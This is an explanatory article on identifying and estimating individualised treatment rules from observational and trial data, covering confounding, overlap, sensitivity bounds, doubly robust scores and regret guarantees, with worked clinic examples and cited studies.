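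Causal effects can also sometimes be identified when unconfoundedness and overlap do not both hold. In *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, Cai, Kalavasis and Mamali (2025) derive a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the average treatment effect from data. It covers some studies without overlap, such as those in which everyone above a cut-off receives the treatment and nobody below it does.

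### What the assumptions never deliver

Unconfoundedness and overlap identify more than means. Imbens applies the same derivation to the event that Y(a) is at most y, which gives the share of people at x whose potential outcome would be that low. Repeating this for every y gives the full distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) at x, including medians and other quantiles.

Unconfoundedness and overlap do not identify the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0). Unconfoundedness restricts how the pair (Y(1), Y(0)) relates to the treatment received, but not how Y(1) relates to Y(0). The clinic's records therefore fit population A and population B equally well, just as the results of a trial would.

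Heckman (2023), in *Principles Underlying Evaluation Estimators*, notes that assuming everyone with the same x has the same effect would give the joint distribution. This is a special assumption, though common in conventional econometrics. It cannot be true of the severe patients, because their average effect on recovery is 0.1 and no individual effect equals 0.1.

### Why randomisation secures unconfoundedness and records cannot confirm it

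In a randomised trial, investigators know that unconfoundedness holds because they know how treatment was assigned. A coin toss cannot depend on a patient's potential outcomes, even through traits nobody measured. Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that the propensity score is then a known function, and that x is known to include every characteristic that both influenced assignment and might be related to the outcome. Kallus observes that, once unconfoundedness is granted, the only technical difference between a trial and an observational study is that the trial's propensity score is known exactly.

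The chance of treatment in a trial can depend on x. If the clinic had used a lottery that treated severe patients with probability 0.8 and mild patients with probability 0.2, the expected results would have been those in the table above. The raw comparison would still have been wrong by 30 points, but the comparison within severity would have been right because the lottery randomised treatment within each severity group. Randomisation does not guarantee consistency, since people in a trial can still affect each other's outcomes. And if patients can refuse their assigned treatment, the lottery no longer determines who receives it.

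If physicians choose whom to treat, they may produce the same table, but unconfoundedness is no longer guaranteed. Unconfoundedness implies that the 400 treated severe patients would have recovered at a rate of 0.3 without the treatment, like the 100 untreated ones. We cannot confirm this from the records, because all 400 were treated. Suppose the physicians withheld the treatment from the frailest severe patients, and the 400 would have recovered at a rate of 0.45 without it. Then μ₀(severe) would be 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.42. If μ₁(severe) were still 0.4, the CATE would be −0.02, and the first-best rule would leave severe patients untreated. Both accounts fit the table, so more records of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

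Testing unconfoundedness therefore requires other data or further assumptions. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, propose comparing the effect estimated from an observational study with the effect found in a trial. If the true effect is the same in both populations, as they assume, a difference too large to be chance points to unmeasured confounding. The comparison must adjust for x, because otherwise the clinic's raw difference of −0.30 would differ from a trial's average effect of zero even though unconfoundedness holds given severity.

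Liu and Xie treat agreement between the two averages as a sign that the assumption holds, but that agreement is weak support for a treatment rule. If confounding made the treatment look 15 points too good for mild patients and 15 points too bad for severe ones, the averages could agree even though the estimated rule was wrong for everyone.

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, test unconfoundedness without a trial, but they need observational data from several sources, such as different hospitals. In each hospital, they estimate how patients' characteristics predict treatment and how characteristics and treatment together predict outcomes. They assume that these two relationships vary independently across hospitals. An unmeasured trait that affects both treatment and outcomes can make the estimated relationships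 vary together, which their test can detect. If the test detects this dependence, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the test can't identify which one. Nor does unconfoundedness necessarily hold if the test detects no dependence.

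## What happens when unconfoundedness or overlap fails

Estimating τ(x) requires the mean outcomes that everyone at x would have with and without treatment. Under confounding, the observed means for treated and untreated people at x are not these means. Without overlap, one of the observed means is missing because either everyone at x was treated or no one was.

### When the records leave out severity

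Suppose the clinic's records omit severity, but the physicians saw it and still treated 80 percent of severe patients and 20 percent of mild ones. Suppose also that mild patients recover with probability 0.95 under treatment, as in an earlier variation, so treatment raises recovery in both groups. Because severity is not recorded, the CATE is the overall average effect, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = +0.075, and the first-best rule treats everyone.

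In the records, however, treatment appears harmful. Among the 500 treated patients, 160 severe and 95 mild cases recovered, a rate of 0.51. Among the 500 untreated patients, the rate was 0.78. The estimated CATE is therefore −0.27, and the estimated rule is to treat nobody. Under that rule, 600 of every 1,000 patients recover instead of 675.

As in the earlier raw comparison, the treated and untreated patients differ in severity, so 0.51 underestimates μ₁ (0.675) and 0.78 overestimates μ₀ (0.60). These errors, which more records would not reduce, total 0.345 and turn a true effect of +0.075 into an estimate of −0.27.

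### Sensitivity models

The clinic can still ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn its estimate. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2018), in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding*, answer this with the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far hidden causes can move the odds of treatment. If u is the hidden cause and e(x, u) is the chance of treatment given both x and u, the model assumes that

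1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

Setting Γ to 1 gives unconfoundedness, and setting it to 2 lets hidden causes double or halve the odds of treatment. At the clinic, half of all patients received the treatment, so the odds in the records are 1. The true odds were 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so Γ must be at least 4 to allow for severity.

By Bayes' rule, the same limit applies to outcomes. Among people with the same x, the chance of any given value of Y(1) can differ between the treated and the untreated by a factor of at most Γ. Of the treated patients, 51 percent recovered and 49 percent did not. If Γ is 2, the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment is at least 25.5 percent (half the recovery rate) and at most 75.5 percent (half the failure rate). Averaging the two halves of the clinic puts μ₁ between 0.38 and 0.63.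 The same reasoning gives a range for μ₀. The lowest possible τ is the lowest μ₁ minus the highest μ₀, and the highest possible τ is the reverse. Rounded to two decimals, the results are:

| Γ | Range for μ₁ | Range for μ₀ | Range for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.78 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.67 to 0.84 | −0.45 to −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.32 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.86 | −0.54 to +0.21 |

The interval includes zero once Γ reaches about 2.2. An investigator who believed that the physicians' private knowledge could at most double the odds of treatment would wrongly conclude that the treatment does harm on average. At Γ = 4, the interval contains the true effect of +0.075 but no longer determines its sign.

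Investigators cannot estimate Γ from the data, but they can gauge its plausible size by leaving out each recorded covariate in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. Kallus and colleagues did this for hormone replacement therapy with data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a clinical trial alongside a large observational study. The trial stopped early because heart attacks had increased, whereas the observational study had suggested that the therapy protects the heart. They estimated effects on blood pressure by age from 2,657 women in the observational study and found a significant benefit between ages 62 and 73. Data on 14,266 women in the trial showed no significant effect above age 67, and the opposite trend with age. With Γ at only 1.22, the observational intervals contained zero for nearly all the women. Leaving out a recorded covariate changed the odds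 by a factor of at most 1.17, so a hidden confounder slightly stronger than the strongest recorded one would put the sign of the effect in doubt.

### Choosing when the interval contains zero

A planner who trusts the interval should treat a group if the interval lies entirely above zero and withhold treatment if it lies entirely below. If the interval contains zero, the planner needs another principle for choosing. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2023) compares several such principles.

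If μ₁ for a group lies between 0.35 and 0.75 and μ₀ between 0.40 and 0.55, then τ lies between −0.20 and +0.35.

| Principle | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the worst-case value | Lowest μ₁ is 0.35, lowest μ₀ is 0.40 | Do not treat |
| Minimise the largest regret relative to the first-best rule | Treating could lose 0.20, not treating could lose 0.35 | Treat |
| Keep current practice unless the interval excludes zero | The interval contains zero | Whatever the clinic does now |

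The regret principle means treating the group when the midpoint of the interval is positive, and here it is +0.075. D'Adamo notes that Manski also allows a lottery to decide who in the group is treated. Treating about 64 percent of the group would limit the largest regret to about 0.13 per person, because at that share the possible loss from treating too many people equals the possible loss from treating too few.

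The interval for τ is not enough to determine the choice under the worst-case principle. Suppose μ₁ lay between 0.50 and 0.70 and μ₀ between 0.35 and 0.70. The interval for τ would again run from −0.20 to +0.35, but the lowest μ₁ would now exceed the lowest μ₀, so the planner would treat.

Kallus and colleagues derive the third principle by minimising the largest possible loss relative to current practice. When the sign of the effect is unknown, departing from current practice might increase the loss, while following it leaves the loss unchanged. If current practice is to treat nobody, the planner treats only groups whose whole interval is above zero. The protection depends on choosing a large enough Γ. In their simulation, where the outcome is a loss and lower is better, the first-best rule averaged −1.68. With 1,000 records and a true Γ of about 4.5, a rule that ignored confounding averaged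 −1.36, compared with −1.51 for one that assumed a Γ of about 1.6 and −1.63 for one that assumed the true Γ. Assuming too much confounding increased the loss far less. When the true Γ was about 1.6, assuming 4.5 gave −1.63 instead of −1.65.

Statistics alone cannot establish any of these principles as the correct one. D'Adamo reports the common objection that worst-case rules are too conservative and react sharply to small changes in the assumed range. In an application to job training, both worst-case rules in the comparison treated nobody. The weakness of keeping current practice is that the planner must first justify that practice. Whichever principle the planner adopts, this ambiguity about the average effect adds to the ambiguity about who is harmed, which remains even when unconfoundedness and overlap hold.

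### Learning such rules from data

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, estimate two kinds of rule under the marginal sensitivity model. One maximises the worst-case value, and the other maximises the worst-case gain over treating nobody, so it treats only where the lowest possible τ is positive. They simulated data sets of 2,000 people with a true Γ of about 4.5, repeating the experiment 100 times. A standard method that assumes unconfoundedness treated 95 percent of people. The worst-case-gain rule had the higher average outcome when the assumed Γ was below the true one. When the assumed Γ was above it, the worst-case-value rule did better because the worst-case-gain rule treated too few people.

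Another application uses the study of the US Job Training Partnership Act, which randomly assigned about 9,200 disadvantaged adults to be eligible for training or not. About 23 percent did not follow their assignment, so participation itself was not random. With earnings over 30 months, less the cost of training, as the outcome, the rule for Γ = 1 enrolled almost everyone. At Γ = 1.5, the worst-case-gain rule enrolled almost no one. The worst-case-value rule still enrolled about 75 percent at Γ = 2, but only about 5 percent at Γ = 2.5. Nobody knows the first-best rule for these workers, so we can't tell from this application which rule is better. But the results do show that a recommendation to train nearly everyone depends on hidden motives for joining being weak.

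Bounds can also come from an instrument, a variable that influences treatment but is unrelated to the hidden causes and affects the outcome only through treatment. Random eligibility for training is an example. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds to choose among several treatments by minimising the largest possible loss relative to the best alternative. Its main simulations had three treatments, an instrument with three levels and 12,000 training records. Without confounding, standard methods chose the first-best treatment for 78 to 93 percent of people, and the best standard method beat the bounds-based methods. Under the strongest confounding, the standard methods chose the first-best treatment for only 57 to about 70 percent. The bounds-based methods declined more slowly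 and performed better than the standard methods from moderate confounding onwards.

That comparison favours the bounds in one respect, because Hruza and colleagues computed them from the true probabilities instead of estimated ones. The bounds-based rules did no better than an uninformed choice when the instrument was useless, but matched the first-best rule when it was strong. Their performance dropped sharply when there were more treatments than instrument levels.

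### When every severe patient received the treatment

Suppose the physicians at the original clinic, which records severity, had treated every severe patient, and 40 percent of those patients recovered. With no untreated severe patients on record, μ₀(severe) could be anything from 0 to 1, so τ(severe) could be anything from −0.6 to +0.4. Even though there is no hidden confounder, more years of the same practice would not narrow this range.

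The principles again lead to different decisions. The worst-case value is 0.4 with treatment and 0 without it, so a planner who maximises the worst-case value would treat. A planner who keeps current practice would also treat. The midpoint of the interval is −0.1, so a planner who minimises the largest regret would withhold treatment. If treatment can be assigned by lottery, that planner would treat 40 percent of severe patients. This would also begin to supply the missing records.

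Investigators can assume that the effect is the same for everyone. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that estimates from groups with overlap would then also apply to groups without it. At the clinic, this assumption would assign the mild patients' effect of −0.1 to the severe patients, whose true effect is +0.1, so the rule would withhold a treatment that helps them on average. Another common remedy, trimming, drops people whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. The average effect among those who remain is an effect for a different population, so it gives a planner no guidance about the severe patients who still need a treatment decision.

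Sometimes the missing mean may not even be well defined. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions that it is philosophically difficult to imagine an outcome under a treatment that a person had no chance of receiving. If no physician would leave a certain kind of patient untreated, it is unclear what going without treatment would involve for that patient.

### When overlap nearly fails

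Suppose instead that the physicians treated 495 of the 500 severe patients. Overlap now holds and τ(severe) is identified, but the estimate of μ₀(severe) depends on the five untreated patients. Inverse propensity weighting counts each of them as 1/0.01 = 100 patients. If the true recovery rate without treatment is 0.3, there is a 47 percent chance that at least two of the five recover, which would put the estimated rate at 0.4 or more and make the treatment look useless or harmful.

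The problem affects a broad class of estimators of the average effect. D'Amour and colleagues cite a lower limit on the variance of these estimators, which includes the variance of Y(0) at x divided by 1 − e(x) and the variance of Y(1) at x divided by e(x). For the severe patients, the first term is 0.21/0.01 = 21, compared with 0.21/0.2 = 1.05 when the physicians left one severe patient in five untreated. Investigators can get below this limit only by assuming something about the outcomes, such as a constant effect. Because these terms grow as e(x) nears 0 or 1, many methods require the propensity score to stay at least a fixed distance from both.

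Learning a treatment rule may not require full overlap. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, observe that picking the rule with the highest estimated value can easily lead to a poor choice, because a rule that few records support can have the highest estimate by chance. They subtract a penalty R(π) from each rule's estimated value V̂(π) and choose the rule π̂ with the highest result. The penalty is large when the data contain few people who received what the rule prescribes.

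Suppose that three of the clinic's five untreated severe patients happen to recover. If the other estimates are accurate, treating nobody appears to have a value of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, compared with 0.65 for treating only severe patients. Before scaling, the penalty is about 0.23 for treating nobody and 0.03 for treating only severe patients. With a scaling factor of 1, the penalised values are about 0.52 and 0.62, so the clinic keeps the better rule of treating only severe patients.

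The guarantee follows in three steps. Suppose every estimated value is within R(π) of the true value, and let π* be the best rule under consideration. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*).

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest penalised value. The regret of π̂ relative to π* is therefore at most twice the penalty for π*, so the bound depends on overlap only for the treatments that π* would choose.

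This helps if past decision makers often chose the best treatment. If they rarely did, the penalty for the best rule is large, and the method tends to favour treatments with more support in the data. In simulations by Jin, Ren and colleagues where the best treatments were very rare, both the penalised and the ordinary method performed poorly. The penalised method beat the ordinary one on many of the 33 real data sets they adapted. Their theory requires a scaling factor larger than 1, though in practice they choose the factor by testing candidates on held-out data. The theory also requires known propensity scores, as in a trial or an online experiment. The clinic would have to estimate its scores, and they leave that case open.

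### The trade-off in adding covariates

Recording more about each person helps guard against confounding, because fewer causes of treatment stay hidden. But the more the records contain, the better they predict who received the treatment, and the closer propensity scores come to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues argue that investigators underestimate this loss of overlap.

Many small differences between treated and untreated people can together weaken overlap. Suppose half the population received the treatment, and each of many independent traits is present in 60 percent of treated people and 40 percent of untreated people. Having a trait multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.5, and lacking it divides them by 1.5. With ten traits, a typical treated person has six and lacks four, which gives odds of 1.5² and a propensity score of 0.69. With fifty traits, a typical treated person has thirty and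 lacks twenty, which gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a score of 0.98.

D'Amour and colleagues prove the general version of this. If propensity scores stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1 as covariates are added, the average difference between the treated and untreated means of those covariates must shrink towards zero, unless the covariates are highly correlated. A trial meets this requirement by design, but it is a strong assumption in an observational study with hundreds of covariates. Trimming doesn't help much either. They show that the share of people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most ten times the error rate of the best possible prediction of who was treated. If the records predict treatment with 99 percent accuracy, trimming to that range discards at least 90 percent of the population.

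Adjusting for some covariates reduces overlap without reducing confounding. A variable that affects treatment but has no other connection with the outcome, such as which physician was on duty, does not confound the comparison, and investigators do better to leave it out of the adjustment. Such variables make the comparison possible because they lead similar patients to receive different treatments. If the clinic's physicians all followed one fixed guideline, and the records held all the variables the guideline used, adjusting for them would leave no confounding, but every patient's propensity score would be 0 or 1.

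## Estimating the rule from a finite sample

Even when unconfoundedness and overlap hold, a planner has only so many records and may not be free to use every rule that x allows. A law may call for a single income cut-off, or hospital staff may need a rule they can apply from memory. Let Π be the class of rules the planner is willing to use, π_Π the best rule in that class, and π̂ the rule learned from the data. The shortfall from the individual oracle rule then has three parts:

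V(oracle) − V(π̂) = [V(oracle) − V(π*)] + [V(π*) − V(π_Π)] + [V(π_Π) − V(π̂)].

The brackets give, in order, the losses from missing information about individuals (the subject of the next section), from keeping to simple rules, and from sampling error. More records reduce only the last.

Suppose the clinic's patients divide equally into four groups by severity and age, with these CATEs:

| Patients | Young | Old |
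|---|---|---|
| Severe | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Mild | +0.02 | −0.22 |

The first-best rule treats everyone except old patients with the mild form and has a value of 0.655. If staff can check only one characteristic, the best choice is severity, which gives a value of 0.65, or five fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients. Suppose the clinic decides in advance to use severity and runs a trial with 100 severe and 100 mild patients in each arm. The estimated effect will have the wrong sign about 7 percent of the time for severe patients and 2 percent of the time for mild ones. On average, these errors reduce recoveries by another four or five per 1,000 patients.

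### Why only errors of sign are costly

An error in τ̂(x) causes a loss only when it gives the estimate the wrong sign, and the loss is then |τ(x)| per person. The average loss at x is therefore |τ(x)| times the probability that τ̂(x) has the wrong sign. The table gives this average loss for an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.067, the trial's standard error for severe patients.

| True effect | Chance of the wrong sign | Average loss per person |
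|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 7% | 0.007 |
| 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.0003 |

A wrong treatment choice loses more when the true effect is larger, but it also becomes rarer. The average loss is greatest when the true effect is about three-quarters of the standard error, where it is only about 0.17 standard errors. Since standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, the worst-case average loss does too.

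Most methods for estimating effects minimise the mean squared error of τ̂(x), which penalises a large error even if it doesn't change the treatment decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that sorting people by the size of their effects is a more general task than deciding whom to treat, and that an algorithm built for the narrower task can make better use of the data. An algorithm built for the general task may use its data to separate effects of +0.3 from effects of +0.5, although the planner would treat both groups. In theory, the narrower algorithm's advantage disappears with unlimited data, because an accurate τ̂ gives the right rule. In one application they cite, building Spotify playlists that lead to longer listening, the advantage persisted with more than half a billion training records.

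If the model of τ(x) is too simple, more data will not close the gap. Suppose a training course changes monthly pay by −$10 for workers with 10 or 12 years of schooling and by +$100 for those with 14 years, and that the three groups are equally large. The straight line that best fits these effects predicts −$28, +$27 and +$82 for the three groups, respectively. A rule based on the line enrols the middle group, which loses from the course. A direct search over cut-offs would find that a cut-off at 13 years enrols only the group that gains.

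### Estimating τ(x) and treating where it is positive

Kitagawa and Tetenov use the term "plug-in rule" for a rule that assigns treatment wherever τ̂(x) is positive. The simplest version fits one regression to the treated people to estimate μ₁(x) and another to the untreated people to estimate μ₀(x), then subtracts the second estimate from the first to get τ̂(x).

Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, explain that separate regressions must each capture everything that predicts the outcome, including much that is unrelated to the treatment effect. The regression that is harder to fit limits the accuracy of the estimated difference. For example, recovery might depend on age, weight and a dozen test results in complicated ways, while the benefit of treatment varies only with severity. τ(x) is then much simpler than either μ₁(x) or μ₀(x), so a method that estimates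 it directly has an advantage.

Doubly robust regression is one such method. It first gives each person i a score,

Γᵢ = μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + (Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) / [ê(Xᵢ)(1 − ê(Xᵢ))] × (Yᵢ − μ̂_T(Xᵢ)),

where μ̂_T is the regression for the treatment that the person received. The score starts from the difference between the two regressions and corrects it by the person's own prediction error, with more weight if their treatment was uncommon for people like them. A final regression of the scores on x then estimates τ(x).

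The 500 severe patients in the clinic's earlier confounded records show how the correction works. The true values are μ₁ = 0.4, μ₀ = 0.3 and e = 0.8. In the table, a wrong outcome model predicts a recovery rate of 0.5 with or without treatment, and a wrong propensity model puts the chance of treatment at 0.5.

| Severe patients | Number | Score, both models right | Score, outcome model wrong | Score, propensity model wrong | Score, both wrong |
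|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 160 | 0.85 | 0.625 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Treated, did not recover | 240 | −0.4 | −0.625 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Untreated, recovered | 30 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −1.3 | −1 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 70 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **Mean score** | | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.10** | **−0.08** |

The mean score equals the true CATE if at least one of the two models is right, hence the name "doubly robust". When both are wrong, the estimate has the wrong sign, and the clinic would leave severe patients untreated.

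Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, compute these scores by cross-fitting. They divide the records into, say, ten parts and obtain the predictions for each part from models fitted to the other nine. A person's outcome therefore doesn't influence the predictions in their own score.

A causal forest estimates τ(x) by comparing treated and untreated people who are similar in the respects that matter for the effect. As Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) describe it in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, the algorithm draws a random sample of the records and repeatedly splits the people in it by their characteristics, choosing splits that make the estimated effects differ as much as possible between subsets, until further splits would make the subsets too small. In their application, it repeats this 3,000 times. For a given x, it then weights each record by how often that person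 falls in the same subset as x, and subtracts the weighted mean outcome of the untreated from that of the treated. A restriction called honesty prevents a person's outcome from affecting that person's own weight.

The best estimator depends on the population. Nobody knows the true effects in real data, so researchers compare estimators on simulated outcomes. One standard benchmark attached simulated outcomes to records of 747 premature infants. TARNet, a neural network that models the two potential outcomes, had clearly beaten causal forests on it. Curth and van der Schaar found that the simulation gave TARNet an advantage because the formulas for treated and untreated outcomes were so different that the effect was as complicated as the outcomes themselves. When they changed the treated outcomes to make the effect a simple linear function of the covariates, the causal forest performed best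 throughout.

They also criticise averaging errors over the benchmark's 100 simulated data sets. The standard deviation of the CATE ranged from 0.04 in one data set to 51.51 in another, so a few extreme data sets dominated the average. Because the benchmark ranks estimators by their errors in τ̂(x), it does not directly show which one leads to the best treatment decisions.

### Three estimates of a rule's value

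To compare rules, a planner needs to estimate V(π) for each one. Cerulli gives three formulas for doing this. Here p̂ᵢ denotes the estimated probability, given Xᵢ, of the treatment that person i actually received.

| Method | Estimated value of rule π |
|---|---|
| Regression | (1/n) Σ μ̂_π(Xᵢ) |
| Weighting | (1/n) Σ 1{Tᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} Yᵢ / p̂ᵢ |
| Doubly robust | (1/n) Σ [ μ̂_π(Xᵢ) + 1{Tᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} (Yᵢ − μ̂_T(Xᵢ)) / p̂ᵢ ] |

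Here μ̂_π(Xᵢ) is person i's predicted outcome under the treatment the rule would choose. The regression formula averages these predictions and is biased if the outcome model is wrong. The weighting formula needs no outcome model but depends on the propensity scores, and a few people with very small p̂ᵢ can dominate the estimate. The doubly robust formula is consistent if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right, though small values of p̂ᵢ can make it unstable too.

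In the doubly robust formula, treating person i instead of leaving them untreated adds their score, Γᵢ, to the sum. A rule's estimated gain over treating nobody is therefore the sum of the scores of the people it treats, divided by n.

### Searching a class of rules

Kitagawa and Tetenov choose the rule with the highest estimated value in a class Π, a method they call empirical welfare maximisation. When propensity scores are known, as in a trial, they estimate each rule's value with the weighting formula. The planner chooses the class, which might contain every cut-off on a weighted sum of education and earnings, or every rule that treats people whose education and earnings each lie on a given side of that variable's threshold. If the budget covers only some of the people a rule selects, Kitagawa and Tetenov assume a lottery allocates the places and compare rules by their value after the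 lottery.

In small samples, adding the same amount to everyone's outcome can change which rule has the highest estimate under the weighting formula, even though it cannot change which rule is best. This happens because the weights of the matching records average to one only in large samples. A researcher could therefore alter the recommendation by recoding the outcome. Kitagawa and Tetenov avoid this by subtracting the sample mean from every outcome before the search.

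Athey and Wager instead use doubly robust scores Γᵢ, choosing the rule π in Π that maximizes the sum of (2π(Xᵢ) − 1)Γᵢ. This sum adds the scores of the people the rule treats and subtracts the scores of the rest. Maximizing it is equivalent to a weighted classification problem in which the sign of Γᵢ is the correct label for person i and the size of Γᵢ is the penalty for getting that label wrong. Existing classification software can therefore solve it, but Athey and Wager's guarantee covers only exact maximization, not faster approximations.

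### What the regret guarantees promise

Kitagawa and Tetenov bound the regret of their rule relative to the best rule in Π. For any rule π in the class,

V(π) − V(π̂) = [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimated value in the class. The regret is therefore at most twice the largest error in V̂ across the rules in the class. A richer class makes a large error more likely, since some poor rule may happen to fit the sample well.

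The bound measures richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of people for whom the class contains every possible pattern of treatment. Rules that treat everyone above a certain age have a VC dimension of 1, because the cut-off can be set to include or exclude any one person, but no cut-off includes a younger person and excludes an older one. Rules that apply a cut-off to a weighted sum of d characteristics have a VC dimension of d + 1.

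If v is the VC dimension, the average regret relative to the best rule in the class is at most

C × (M/κ) × √(v/n),

where C is a fixed constant, M is the range of the outcome, and κ is the smallest distance of the propensity score from 0 or 1. The result requires unconfoundedness, overlap, bounded outcomes, a finite VC dimension and known propensity scores. It does not require a correct model of τ(x). Four times as many records halve the bound.

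Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove that no method can guarantee an average regret below about 0.03 × M × √(v/n) for every population that meets these conditions. With 1,000 records, a VC dimension of 3 and outcomes between 0 and 1, this limit is about 0.0016. The two bounds shrink at the same rate, so other methods can improve the constant but not the rate.

Regret can fall faster as the sample grows if few people have a CATE near zero and the class contains the first-best rule. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that the share of people with |τ(X)| below t is at most (t/η)^α, where η and α are positive constants. Their bound on regret then shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). Without the assumption, 100 times as many records reduce the bound by a factor of 10. With α = 1, they reduce it by a factor of about 22, and if no one has an effect close to zero, the factor approaches 100.

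When the propensity scores are unknown, Kitagawa and Tetenov estimate either those scores or τ(x) before searching the class. Their bound then shrinks only as fast as those estimates improve, which is usually slower than 1/√n. Athey and Wager recover a bound proportional to √(v/n) by using doubly robust scores and cross-fitting. The main bias in these scores comes from the product of the errors in the outcome and propensity models. With 10,000 records, typical errors of 0.1 in each model multiply to 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. Athey and Wager's bound requires this product to shrink faster than 1/√n. It also requires overlap, unconfoundedness or a suitable instrument, and a class that does not grow too quickly with the sample. Unlike Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound, it holds only in sufficiently large samples.

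The survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes Athey and Wager's main contribution as showing that similar regret guarantees are possible with observational data. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) uses the same kind of cross-fitted scores for a welfare measure other than the mean.

These guarantees do not limit the welfare lost by restricting the choice to rules in Π. If the best rule in Π falls far short of the first-best rule, so will π̂, however many records the planner collects. But without the restriction, the guarantees no longer hold. Kitagawa and Tetenov cite a result by the economist Jörg Stoye that applies when characteristics vary continuously, as income does, and there is no limit on how sharply outcomes change with x. The worst-case regret relative to the first-best rule then does not approach zero even as the sample grows, because the first-best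 rule may switch between treating and not treating too often to detect from any finite sample.

### When the same data choose and judge the rule

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to 11,204 adults from the Job Training Partnership Act study, of whom two-thirds were eligible for training. The rules could use only years of education and earnings in the previous year. The table gives the estimated gain in 30-month earnings per member of the population, compared with making nobody eligible. The net figures subtract $774 for each person assigned to the programme.

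| Rule | Share eligible, ignoring cost | Gain, ignoring cost | Share eligible, counting cost | Gain, net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $385 |
| Best pair of thresholds | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| Best linear cut-off | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Plug-in rule from linear regressions | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| Plug-in rule from flexible regressions | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

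The direct search and the linear regressions both produce a linear cut-off. The regressions predict larger effects for people with higher previous earnings, but the cut-off from the direct search, which has the highest estimated value, favours people with lower earnings. The gains are quite uncertain. Net of cost, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain from the best linear cut-off runs from −$107 to $1,532.

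Kitagawa and Tetenov calculated these gains from the same people whose records they used to choose the rules. The flexible regressions have by far the largest estimated gains, but these estimates are also likely to be the most inflated, because a flexible rule can fit chance patterns in a sample more closely than a linear one. The flexible rules also produce a patchwork of eligible and ineligible groups, which Kitagawa and Tetenov consider hard to use in public policy.

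The inflation arises because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. If three treatments work equally well and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by about 0.85 standard errors on average.

Cerulli's demonstration of policy-learning software for Stata shows how much can go wrong in a small sample. The simulated training data cover 56 students, 34 in classes with standard tests, 13 in classes with hard tests and 9 in classes with very hard tests. The outcome is a later performance score. The software fits linear regressions on two background characteristics and assigns each student to the type of class with the highest predicted score.

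| Value of | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 124.19 | 109.50 | 125.31 |
| Actual assignments | 68.95 | 82.10 | 89.24 |
| Difference | 55.24 | 27.41 | 36.07 |

Cerulli takes the differences as evidence that the learned rule would have greatly improved scores. But all three estimates for the rule come from the 56 records used to choose it, and the regression formula also reuses the predictions that the rule maximises. The three figures in the bottom row, for the actual assignments, also differ by up to 20 points, a factor of two. Yet the value of those assignments is the mean score that the students achieved, which requires no counterfactual estimate.

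The software also reports a value of 139.97 for 56 new students. This figure averages predictions from the same regressions, since Cerulli kept only the students' background characteristics and discarded their outcomes. It therefore does not test the rule, though Cerulli describes it as strong performance on unseen data.

### Testing rules on held-out records

Cross-validation gives a fairer test because it estimates the rule's value on data that were not used to learn the rule. Athey and Wager used ten-fold cross-validation on a trial of GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. The trial covered 19,170 people in four counties, with 28 covariates. Because the chance of treatment differed between counties, they could turn the trial into an observational study by ignoring each person's county, and then check the results against the true treatment probabilities.

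One study compared a causal forest with decision trees that use at most one or two yes-or-no questions about each person. Each rule's score is the difference in mean quarterly income, net of a $140 treatment cost, between following the rule and doing the opposite.

| Rule | Estimate without county data | Estimate with true treatment probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | $95 | $80 |
| Two-question tree, weighting | $73 | $55 |
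| One-question tree, doubly robust | $65 | $50 |
| Two-question tree, doubly robust | $98 | $81 |

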